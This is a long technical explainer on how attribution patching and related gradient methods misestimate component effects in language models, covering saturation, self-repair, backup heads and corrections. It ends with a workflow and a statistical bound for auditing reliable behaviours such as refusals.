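On the names task in Pythia-410M, correcting the estimates in one step more than doubled the top-five error. The five heads with the largest average estimates were the right ones before the correction, but two were wrong afterward. Zhang and Wang attribute this to unusually large changes in activation, which make the second-order term overshoot. Adding a third-order term also failed, but using three or more steps brought the error back down. One step is a risky default because a researcher who doesn't know the true effects has no direct way to tell whether the second-order term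 will overshoot.

On the facts task, the correction barely helped with Pythia-410M. This fits the earlier observation that even integrated gradients left most of the error uncorrected.

### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to predict which estimates are wrong. Their reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |linear estimate|)

Despite the name, a high R is a sign that the uncorrected estimate may be unreliable. For L4H11, the correction raised the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404, so R is 0.230/0.174 = 1.32. Zhang and Wang suggest treating R values above about 0.3 as suspect, which would have flagged this head. The corrected estimate is still only about half the true effect, but it raises the head's rank from 27th to 12th.

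In a test on 3,600 estimates in Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%. It flagged 40% of all the estimates, but only 36% of those flagged were actually that bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were badly wrong, compared with 3% of those left unflagged. A low score is therefore good evidence that an estimate is sound, but estimates with high scores are worth checking rather than rejecting outright.

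The score worked much better when the quarter of components with the smallest effects was excluded. Among the remaining components, a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher R than a randomly chosen good one more than 97% of the time in every model tested.

### What happens to the score on a plateau

On a plateau, the linear estimate and the curvature are both close to zero, and R is the ratio of two tiny numbers. For a sigmoid, this ratio is surprisingly informative. With a starting score z and a change of δ, it works out as

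R = ½ × |δ| × |1 − 2σ(z)|

At a score of 6, the last factor is 0.995. For a change of −8, R is 3.98, which clearly indicates that the linear estimate is unreliable. For a change of −0.1, R is 0.05, which correctly indicates that the estimate is fine. The slope and the curvature shrink at the same rate as the score rises, so their ratio doesn't vanish even far out on the plateau. R can therefore show that an estimate is unreliable even when the second-order term can't repair it because the correction only adds one tiny number to another.

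R is undefined when a ReLU is off, because the estimate and the curvature are both exactly zero. The same happens to a sigmoid at a score of 20, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds its output to exactly 1. Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite whenever the linear estimate is zero, so the component is flagged. This is cautious, but it also flags every component that really has no effect, and the correction for all of them is zero.

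A component's small direct effect can hide a plateau. Suppose a component adds 0.5 to the metric directly and also holds a sigmoid gate open, raising the gate's score from −2 to 6. Removing the component changes the metric by −0.5 directly and −0.878 through the gate, for a total of −1.378. The linear estimate is −0.520 and the second-order term is −0.079, so R is only 0.15. By this measure the estimate counts as reliable, although it misses more than 60% of the effect. This case is plausible because components in a transformer often act through several routes at once.

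The curvature can also be zero where the linear estimate is badly wrong. At a sigmoid score of 0, R is exactly 0, but the linear estimate for a change of −8 in the score is four times the actual change in the output.

For estimates near zero, Zhang and Wang recommend using a bound on the absolute error instead. This bound depends on how fast the Hessian changes between the clean and reference activations. They estimated that rate by computing Hessian-vector products at three points along the path, and the resulting bound held in 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. But a researcher willing to do that much work for one component could patch it instead.

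### When exact patching takes less compute

The same objection applies to the correction. For one component, a Hessian-vector product takes a forward pass and two backward passes, about as much compute as five forward passes, while computing the exact patch effect takes one forward pass.

The correction can save compute only if a single calculation covers many components. Zhang and Wang describe such a version, which changes all the components together and calculates each one's share from the result. In Pythia-410M, it took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, versus 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching. However, each share then includes the component's interactions with the others.

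Calculating a correction for several inputs together can make a correct estimate wrong. For example, when both inputs to the function x₁ × x₂ are 1, removing either one lowers the output by 1, exactly as the linear estimate predicts. The curvature for each input alone is zero, so correcting each estimate in isolation changes nothing. Calculating the correction with both inputs changing together adds 0.5 to each estimate, which turns a correct −1 into −0.5. Integrated gradients divides the credit the same way.

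Zhang and colleagues timed the isolated version on neurons in Gemma-2-9B. Correcting 256 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer took about 19 seconds with one step and 169 seconds with five. Patching all 14,336 exactly took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task. In a separate test on attention heads, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements, partly because the exact measurements ran in batches. Zhang and Wang mainly compared their method with integrated gradients for one head at a time, which would have taken about 25 days on a single GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method does save time over integrated gradients, but exact patching was the more relevant comparison.

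The curvature is still useful for diagnosing why estimates fail and, to some extent, predicting which ones will. But it is hard to recommend over direct measurement for finding the effects of individual components.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses a few exact measurements to correct the estimates for unmeasured components, since errors on a single prompt tend to share a sign. For the neurons in one layer, the method works as follows:

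1. Estimate all the effects with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates into eight equal groups, and measure eight neurons from each group exactly.
3. Find the median error of these 64 neurons and add it to every estimate that remains unmeasured.
4. Use another 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

Suppose five unmeasured neurons have true effects that exceed their estimates by 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 and −0.01. The absolute errors add up to 0.13. Adding the median, 0.03, to every estimate reduces the total to 0.06, though it makes the last estimate worse.

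Zhang and colleagues compared this adjustment with spending the same running time on exact measurements of the neurons with the largest estimates. With the adjustment, the average error in Gemma-2-9B was 17% lower for names, 26% lower for facts and 20% lower for matching verbs to subjects. It was 11% to 24% lower in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B. The 64 neurons used for the adjustment have to be representative. When the researchers used the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the adjustment made the remaining errors worse in eight of nine settings.

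The gain is small in absolute terms because the errors were already small. On a subset of the Gemma prompts, the total error for facts fell from 1.73% of the total effect to 1.23%. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so Guided-AP mainly improves the estimates for the many neurons with minor effects.

It also does little for a neuron that looks idle because of saturation. Such a neuron gets the same small adjustment as all the others and has a 1 in 224 chance of being among the 64 sampled.

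Guided-AP can also use measurements from earlier prompts to correct its estimates on new ones. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues measured 1,600 effects of attention heads over 50 prompts and calculated each measured head's average error. They then added this error to the head's average estimate over 100 new prompts. For facts, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% in one model and 79% in the other, without any exact measurements on the new prompts.

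These larger figures compare Guided-AP with uncorrected estimates, not with exact measurements that take the same time. Preparing the correction takes so long that it saves time only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts, and for 100 prompts exact measurement was better in every setting. Only 13% to 18% of the heads had any measurements, so the rest kept their original estimates. The correction also didn't reliably help on other tasks. It brought no clear gain for matching verbs to subjects, and the error rose by 52% for names in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues had measured each head mostly on prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors there may not have been typical.

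### Relevance patching

RelP, the method of Jafari and colleagues, needs no extra passes. It leaves the forward pass unchanged and alters the slopes in the backward pass. It treats LayerNorm's scaling factor as a constant and changes how activation functions pass the gradient back.

The common activation function GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), which rises from near 0 for large negative inputs to near 1 for large positive ones. RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant, so the slope becomes GELU(x)/x. This is the average slope between 0 and x, much like the ratio DeepLIFT uses. The same rule gives min(1, x) a slope of ½ instead of 0 at x = 2, and multiplying that slope by the input gives the correct effect of 1.

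The rule helps less with neurons that something else has switched off. In the earlier example, a suppressor lowers a neuron's input from 3 to −2. If the neuron uses a GELU instead of a ReLU, removing the suppressor raises the neuron's output by 3.04. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 0.43, because GELU slopes slightly downwards at −2. RelP predicts a rise of 0.11, which has the right sign but is about 27 times too small.

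Some newer models multiply two numbers that both depend on the same input. Gradient times input then counts the product twice, just as it gives 2x² for the function x². RelP halves the gradient at these products to avoid the double counting.

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts for the names task, with the logit difference as the metric. The table shows how well the estimates from attribution patching and RelP correlated with measured patch effects in four of their eight models.

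| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

RelP had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching was already very good. The weakest results were for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. With only one model of that size, it isn't clear whether RelP gets worse with scale or just works less well on Qwen2-7B.

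A correlation also doesn't measure overall scale. Estimates that were all ten times too small could still have a correlation of 1, so these figures can't be compared directly with Zhang and Wang's errors. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their main comparison because it had been tested on larger components.

The paper lists a rule for attention that treats the attention weights as constants, but Jafari and colleagues didn't use it in these experiments. The softmax kept its ordinary gradient, so RelP did not correct for saturated attention. RelP's large gains for feed-forward outputs must have come from the other changes. This supports Zhang and Wang's view that steps later in the network cause much of the error, at least for components as large as a whole layer.

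### Single effects and whole circuits

A method that accurately estimates each component's effect doesn't always find the best circuit. The components' joint effect also depends on their interactions, which patching one component at a time doesn't measure.

Zhang and Wang tested their correction on circuits in three models, using a public benchmark that measures how well circuits of increasing size reproduce the full model's behaviour. With five steps, the correction outperformed both a single gradient and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's scores in five of six settings. The exception was the names task in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG scored 3.29 for recovering performance, compared with 2.15 for the five-step correction, and a single gradient came closest to the full model's behaviour. Edin and colleagues designed their altered softmax slope for circuits, but it gave worse estimates for single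 heads in 12 of 13 comparisons.

The strongest results for RelP are also about circuits. Jafari and colleagues looked for circuits that match verbs to subjects in Pythia-70M, and RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compared the two methods on similar tasks with a Llama 3 model. RelP did better in almost all settings, and circuits of about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP to select neurons, but treats the selection as hypotheses and tests them by intervening on the neurons.

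For single effects, it is usually best to estimate every component's effect and then measure a generous shortlist exactly. The errors are often concentrated in a few components. In one GPT-2 example, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Similarly, a small minority of components caused most of the extra work in the tests by Kramár and colleagues. Measuring the top 30 heads instead of the top 20 would have included L4H11. The list would have to be much longer to include a component with an estimate of exactly zero, and in a model as small as GPT-2 it is easier to patch all 144 heads.

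## Can removing a component outright also miss it?

Removing a component gives its patch effect exactly, but that effect can be zero even when the component is performing a function. This happens when something else does the same job at the same time, or takes over once the component is gone. A better estimate can't help, because the true effect is zero.

Shrikumar and colleagues' example, min(1, x₁ + x₂) with both inputs at 1, shows the problem because either input alone is enough. The table compares it with x₁ × x₂, which needs both inputs.

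| Measurement | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁ × x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each input at (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Change on removing one input | 0 | −1 |
| Change on removing both | −1 | −1 |
| Change on restoring one input, starting from (0, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With min(1, x) at x = 2, removing x showed that the gradient was wrong. Here removal agrees with the gradient, so a researcher who checks the estimate against an exact measurement will think it is right. Removing both inputs and then restoring one shows when either is enough, but this test misses both inputs of the product. Integrated gradients gives all four inputs a score of 0.5, so it misses none of them, but it doesn't distinguish a function that needs both inputs from one that needs either one.

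### Backup heads

Language models contain less tidy versions of this. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. Heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Knocking out these heads caused others, called backup name movers, to start copying the name, which they don't normally do. The researchers also found negative name movers, which lower that name's score and make the model less confident.

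Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups matter in the same circuit. Removing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. It also raised the eight backups' direct contribution (what they add to the logit difference without going through later components) from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

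To test whether the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the backups' outputs at their ordinary values. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The backups' direct contribution had risen by 1.11, about twice as much, so other components probably compensated for some of the loss.

This is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed a whole attention layer from a language model recalling facts, another attention layer compensated for it. They also found that late feed-forward layers lower the probability of whichever token is currently most likely. They were surprised to see both effects in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups.

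Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data, replacing one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. They then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect on that logit:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

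If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found some self-repair for many heads in later layers, in several families of models. It was seldom complete and varied a great deal from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the removed head, so the model did better without that head. They thought a single clear explanation was unlikely.

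One cause needs no backup component at all. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, and the final LayerNorm then divides everything else by a smaller number. With S and S′ as the normalising factor before and after removal,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The logit would have fallen by 0.5 if the scale had stayed fixed, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

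### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a backup component's response is present all along, rather than starting only when another component fails. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer.

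Instead of deleting these core neurons, they changed the neurons' signal by degrees. On their scale, a dose λ of +1 is the activation on the actual statement, −1 is the activation on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. At each dose they measured how much some later unit contributed to the answer. A component that switches on after a failure would contribute a steady amount and then jump. The contributions instead followed something close to a straight line:

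contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes at a dose of 0, and γ measures how strongly it responds to the core neurons. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, which pushes back more as the core neurons push harder towards the answer. Of the 81 later units tested, 52 were counterweights, 16 reinforced the core neurons, and 13 showed no reliable response. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for names, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

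If this is right, much of self-repair is not an error in the gradient. Suppose a component contributes 1.0 × λ and a counterweight contributes 0.2 − 0.6 × λ, where λ is the dose. Their total is 0.6 at a dose of 1 and 0.2 at a dose of 0, so removing the component's signal lowers the total by 0.4. The gradient with respect to λ is also 0.4 (1.0 − 0.6). Removal and the gradient both correctly measure the net effect, although the component directly contributes 1.0.

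The evidence for a straight line comes mostly from one task with a one-word answer, and from units whose weights already pointed to words about truth or falsity. The response was also linear only between −1 and +1, and levelled off outside that range.

However, counteraction of this general kind is common in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the next layer's correction. The pattern was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and had begun to appear by 21%. It doesn't occur in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads in that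 model.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that counterweights can run out. It describes removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another from Pythia-410M. Each removal weakened copy suppression, in which certain heads push down a token that the model is already predicting. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression was left to release, while the backup heads' response had kept growing. Cutting the retrieval heads' direct contribution only to selected backup heads did not produce the response that full removal did, so the backups weren't simply reacting to a gap in their own input.

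### Which value to put in a component's place

Removing a component always means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value can change the result. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. Replacing the activation with the midpoint, 4, removes the neuron's information about the answer. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −4 on the scale used by Ahmad and colleagues, which signals "false" four times as strongly as the false statement itself does.

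Replacing the activation with its average over a dataset is safer but not always neutral. If the average is 4.5, this pair gets a dose of +0.5, so half the signal remains. For another pair, with activations of 4.2 and 4.0, the same average gives a dose of +4, which makes the neuron's signal four times stronger instead of removing it. A value taken from a random prompt can fall anywhere on the scale.

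Normalisation adds to the disagreement. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The final normalising factor shrank on 91% of these tokens when the replacement came from other text, 99% when it was the head's average output, and 100% when it was zero. For another head in the last layer, where only normalisation can change in response, replacing the output with zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head itself had been raising it.

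No replacement consistently gives the most accurate linear estimate. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 13.2% when replacing activations with zeros and 4.9% when using activations from other prompts. In Pythia-410M the order was reversed, with errors of 9.4% and 13.3%. A measured effect therefore depends on the replacement, and a surprising effect of zero is worth checking with a different one.

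### Two positions with the same content

Self-repair can also happen inside a single attention head. Edin and colleagues give the example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we lower the first attention score far enough, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which holds the same value, and the output stays at 1. The output also stays at 1 if we lower only the second score. If we lower both, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0.

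Both the gradient and the effect of lowering one score are close to zero here, unlike in a head that puts all its weight on one position.

The proof starts from the gradient of an attention score, which can also be written as

∂M/∂z_j = s_j × Σ_{k≠j} s_k (g_j − g_k)

As before, s is an attention weight and g is the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. Call a position significant if its weight is above some small threshold ε, and suppose that all the significant positions have the same g. For a significant position j, every term that compares it with another significant position is then zero. The remaining terms each contain a weight of at most ε, so

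|∂M/∂z_j| ≤ ε × s_j × Σ |g_j − g_k|

where the sum runs over the other, negligible positions. The gradient can be tiny even if g itself is large, because raising one score takes weight from positions that are just as useful.

A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a more realistic example has weights of 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001. The gradient for each of the first two scores is 0.0005. Lowering one of these scores by 10 reduces the output by only 0.001, but lowering both by 10 reduces it by 0.956.

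Whether calculating the softmax exactly helps depends on which vector the researcher patches. Replacing one of the two keys changes one score, so the measured effect really is tiny, and recalculating the softmax exactly, as AtP* does, would also give a tiny effect. Replacing the query can lower both scores at once. The measured effect may then be large, but plain attribution patching still adds up two gradients that are close to zero, so the exact calculation improves the estimate.

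Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in real models. They took the most important 1% of attention weights, kept those where at least two positions had weights above 0.01, and counted a case as self-repair if the g's of these positions were nearly equal. They found some cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the summed effects of removing each alone. The counts depend on the thresholds, and the criteria select for cases where redistribution should occur, but the joint removals confirm that it does occur.

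### Estimating the joint effect

The remedy is the altered softmax slope described earlier, which comes from raising the softmax's temperature to 2. This gives the third position more weight, so the useful positions no longer dominate the average. In the example with a weight of 0.001, each gradient rises from 0.0005 to 0.0054. The estimate for lowering both scores by 10 improves from −0.010 to −0.107, still only a ninth of the true value. In the tests by Edin and colleagues, the altered gradient matched joint removals better than the ordinary gradient did.

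Their full method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), adds two of RelP's rules, the constant scaling factor in LayerNorm and the halved gradient at products. On the circuit benchmark that Zhang and Wang also used, GIM averaged 2.13 for recovering performance, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for a single gradient. GIM and EAP-IG were about equal on the benchmark's other measure, how closely the circuits match the full model.

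The benchmark also includes exact patching of single connections for three settings with small models. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, exact patching scored 2.30 and GIM 2.24. But in a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, exact patching scored 1.21 on names and 0.85 on multiple-choice questions, while GIM scored 2.02 and 2.47. A method can therefore find circuits better than exact measurements of single removals do.

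The altered softmax probably isn't the main reason for GIM's success. Edin and colleagues left out each of GIM's three changes in turn, scored the words of an input, and measured how much the model's prediction worsened when they deleted the highest-scoring words. For yes-or-no questions in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the full method scored 0.69, compared with 0.68 without the altered softmax, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.36 without the constant scaling factor. The altered softmax made more difference in some other settings, but its effect was usually the smallest of the three.

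For single heads, GIM did worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons by Zhang and Wang. The error on the five most important heads increased from 18% with attribution patching to 55% with GIM for names in GPT-2 Small, and from 61% to 90% for facts in Gemma-2-9B. GIM did better only on the task of choosing a later year in GPT-2 Small, where it reduced the error from 44% to 41%. GIM also identified fewer of the important heads. For facts in Llama-3.1-8B, its top five included 24% of the true top five on average, compared with 46% for attribution patching.

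Zhang and Wang don't consider this a refutation, because GIM aims to find connections that work together in a circuit, not to estimate what one head does alone. When components are redundant, an estimate of their joint effect should exceed the effect of one alone. The constant scaling factor may also contribute, since Kramár and colleagues expected it to worsen estimates for single heads. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M, however, GIM reduced the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, so its errors seem to be worst for the heads that matter most.

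### Who gets the credit?

Edin and colleagues explain why they want the joint effect with an example from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. Stopping only one soldier would not have saved the prisoner, so testing them one at a time makes both look innocent. Their responsibility is visible only when both are stopped.

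If removing a component changes nothing, it scores zero, and someone who wants to shrink the network can delete it. But that score applies only while the rest of the network is intact. When two components are redundant with each other, each scores zero, but after one is deleted, the network needs the one that remains. The two zeros therefore don't mean that the network can do without both.

The disagreement is mostly about what the score should measure. If it should measure what the network would lose without this one component, the score is zero. But a circuit is meant to identify what produced the output, and leaving out both soldiers would be wrong, so crediting both makes more sense there.

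Crediting both soldiers is less convincing when one is a true backup. Suppose the second soldier fires only if the first one misses. Stopping either soldier alone still makes no difference, but when the first shot hits, the second soldier does nothing. To tell this case from Pearl's, we need to know what each soldier actually did as well as what would have happened otherwise. The backups in GPT-2 Small are somewhere in between, because they already contributed 0.57 while the main name movers were working.

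Edin and colleagues accept that the right score depends on the causal question. The joint effect is the right one if the change of interest would affect several attention scores together, and the individual effect is right otherwise. Their method assumes that every change affects all the interacting scores, an assumption they call naive.

### Removing several components together

Removing components in groups finds redundancy directly, but there are too many groups to try. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues avoid searching them all by starting from a group that is already known to matter. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head, once with the known group in place and once without it, and rank the heads by how much larger the effect is without the group. This takes two forward passes per head, plus two that all the heads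 share.

They also prove that measurements of single components in the intact network can't always find a backup. For example, suppose a network outputs max(x₁, x₂) and ignores a third input, x₃, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = x₃ = 1. Then x₂ and x₃ have the same activation, the same gradient of 0 and the same removal effect of 0. But if we set x₁ to zero, removing x₂ lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing x₃ still does nothing.

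Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight known backups in GPT-2 Small. The table shows the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen head of another kind, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Probability |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Removing one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 0.665 |
| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |

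Exact removal did worse than attribution patching here. Gong and colleagues used AtP* to estimate the heads' effects before and after removing the name movers, and ranking heads by the difference gave a result of 0.938. Gradients were therefore adequate for this purpose, as long as the researcher also computed them in the network without the name movers.

The method depends on knowing which group to remove. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage gave a result of only 0.40. The evidence for other behaviours is weaker. The ranking agreed with measured self-repair in 11 of 12 tests across four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

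Patching in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the reference run, doesn't require knowing beforehand which components are redundant with each other, because patching either of two redundant components is enough to restore the behaviour.

Testing both removal and restoration can still miss a component. Suppose the output is min(1, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂), so it reaches 1 if both inputs in either pair are 1. When all four inputs are 1, removing x₁ changes nothing because the second pair still brings the output to 1. When all four are 0, restoring x₁ changes nothing because y₁ is still 0. The same is true of the other three inputs. Integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0.25, and a researcher can confirm their roles by removing x₁ and x₂ together or restoring x₁ and y₁ together.

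## How should an audit examine a behaviour the model performs reliably?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much the errors in gradient scores matter in practice. On an online forum, one critic argued that it is backwards to use scores that miss what a network has learned to do reliably, since this is presumably some of its most important structure. Another participant replied that gradient scores, especially integrated gradients, nearly match the scores from ablating each component. The critic accepted integrated gradients, and said they did not know how often saturation causes trouble in current language models.

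Good evidence supports the reply. Kramár and colleagues found that plain attribution patching beat every other fast method they tried. In one of the two robot-control models that Wulff and Cangelosi studied, estimated and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.972. But in the other, the estimates had the wrong sign when the instruction's directions were reversed, and for other changes they increasingly underestimated the effects in later layers. Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that the method's reliability "should not be assumed to generalise across architectures".

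A high correlation can also hide the misses that worry the critic. Suppose a model has 1,000 components. Removing any one of eleven of them changes the metric by 1, and removing any of the rest changes nothing. If the estimates are correct for every component except one of the eleven, which is scored zero, their correlation with the true effects is still 0.95. That is an excellent result for a researcher who wants a rough map of a mechanism, but the behaviour an auditor is examining may depend on the missed component. Agreement with ablation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate and the ablation effect can both be zero for a redundant component.

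Both sides have a point, but the critic's matters more in an audit because local sensitivity methods are most likely to miss components that work with certainty.

### Why reliable behaviours are hard to screen

When a model recalls a well-known fact or declines a plainly harmful request, it usually gives its answer a probability close to 1. The attention heads that locate the relevant words may attend only to those words, and several components may each be enough to produce the answer.

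The effects of these conditions multiply. By the chain rule, the gradient of the log probability with respect to an attention score contains the factors 1 − p from the output and s(1 − s) from the attention weight. If the answer has a probability of 0.999 and the head puts 0.98 of its weight on one position, the product of these factors is 0.00002. If p and s are both 0.5, the product is 0.125, about 6,000 times larger. An auditor who averages such gradients over a hundred clear requests and five borderline ones will mostly learn how the model handles the borderline ones.

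Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found signs of redundancy in a simple behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". To make it guess generic names instead, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all its attention heads, weakening the signal those heads use to identify the name of an aunt or uncle. When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head starts to.

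Researchers have mostly studied confidence, saturation and redundancy separately, so it isn't clear how often all three affect the same behaviour. An audit should still allow for all of them, since each one hides components in a different way.

### Setting up the comparison

The audit should use a metric that keeps changing as the model becomes more certain, such as the logit difference. A model can begin a refusal in many ways, so the auditor can add up the probabilities of several typical refusal openings, do the same for the openings of ordinary answers, and use the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums.

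The reference prompt has to change the behaviour. For a refusal, a suitable reference is a harmless request that the model answers and that has nearly the same wording as the original. A harmful request on another topic would be a poor choice, because a component that detects harm would have a similar activation on both prompts. The auditor should therefore record the metric on both prompts before patching.

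Even with a good pair of prompts, some parts of the mechanism may not differ between the two. Kramár and colleagues point out that a head's query can have a negligible patch effect for this reason, so they also patch the head's output. It helps to use several reference prompts that differ from the clean prompt in different ways.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a component's effect. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components with a real effect on only one kind of prompt, such as those containing a particular name, so their average effect was low. If a safeguard works differently for different kinds of request, the auditor needs separate results for each kind.

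### From estimates to measurements

The auditor should take gradients in both the clean run and the reference run, and keep a component if either gradient gives a large estimate of its effect. This needs only one more backward pass than ordinary attribution patching, and it finds components that are saturated when the behaviour is present but not when it is absent. For queries and keys, an exact recomputation of the softmax removes the most predictable error.

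The next step is to patch the components on this shortlist exactly, along with those whose estimates look unreliable. Zhang and Wang call their version of this workflow Screen–Flag–Fix: estimate every effect, flag the components with a high reliability score, and correct only those. They also prove a limit on the error in the sum of all the effects:

error ≤ τ × Σ|unflagged estimates| + Σ L‖δ‖³/6

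Here τ is the threshold for flagging, and the last sum bounds the remainders from the Taylor expansion. If τ is 0.3 and the sizes of the unflagged estimates add up to 2, the first term is 0.6. But the effect of leaving a flat region is mostly in the remainder, so for reliable behaviours the last term can be far larger than the first. Exact patching removes this error for flagged components, but not for unflagged components in flat regions.

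If the audit covers many prompts, measurements on the early ones can guide how it examines the later ones. Zhang and colleagues showed that the size of the errors matters for this choice, not their sign. An estimate that is 0.5 too high on half the prompts and 0.5 too low on the rest has an average error of zero but is wrong on every prompt.

Because components can be redundant, the auditor should also remove the shortlisted ones together, repeat the screening with them removed, and patch clean activations into the reference run.

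The audit should end by setting all other components to their reference values and testing whether the selected components reproduce the behaviour. Accurate estimates of each component's individual effect don't guarantee that they will.

### A bound on what the audit missed

An important component may still be missing from the shortlist. Kramár and colleagues designed a statistical test that limits how large its effect could be. The test patches many of the leftover components at once:

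1. Set the shortlist aside (the top 1,024 components in their examples).
2. Draw a random subset of the rest, including each component with a small probability q. They tried 1% and 3%.
3. Patch the whole subset in one forward pass, on a randomly chosen pair of prompts, and record the change in the metric.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. For each component, take the average change for subsets that include it and subtract the average for subsets that don't. Call this difference d.

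If the effects of different components simply add up, the other components contribute equally to both averages, and d estimates the component's own effect. Each forward pass adds information about every leftover component.

Most statistical tests start from the hypothesis that there is no effect. This one starts from the hypothesis that a large effect remains, meaning that at least one leftover component has an effect of size θ or more, and tries to reject it. For each component it computes

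t = (θ − |d|) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of subsets with and without the component, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of the recorded changes. A large t means that an effect of size θ would be unlikely to produce such a small difference. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, turns t into a p-value.

The test uses the highest p-value among the components, because the auditor wants to rule out a large effect for every component. For the same reason, it needs no correction for the number of components. A computer then searches for the smallest θ that the test can still reject at the chosen confidence level. The audit reports this value as the largest missed effect consistent with the data.

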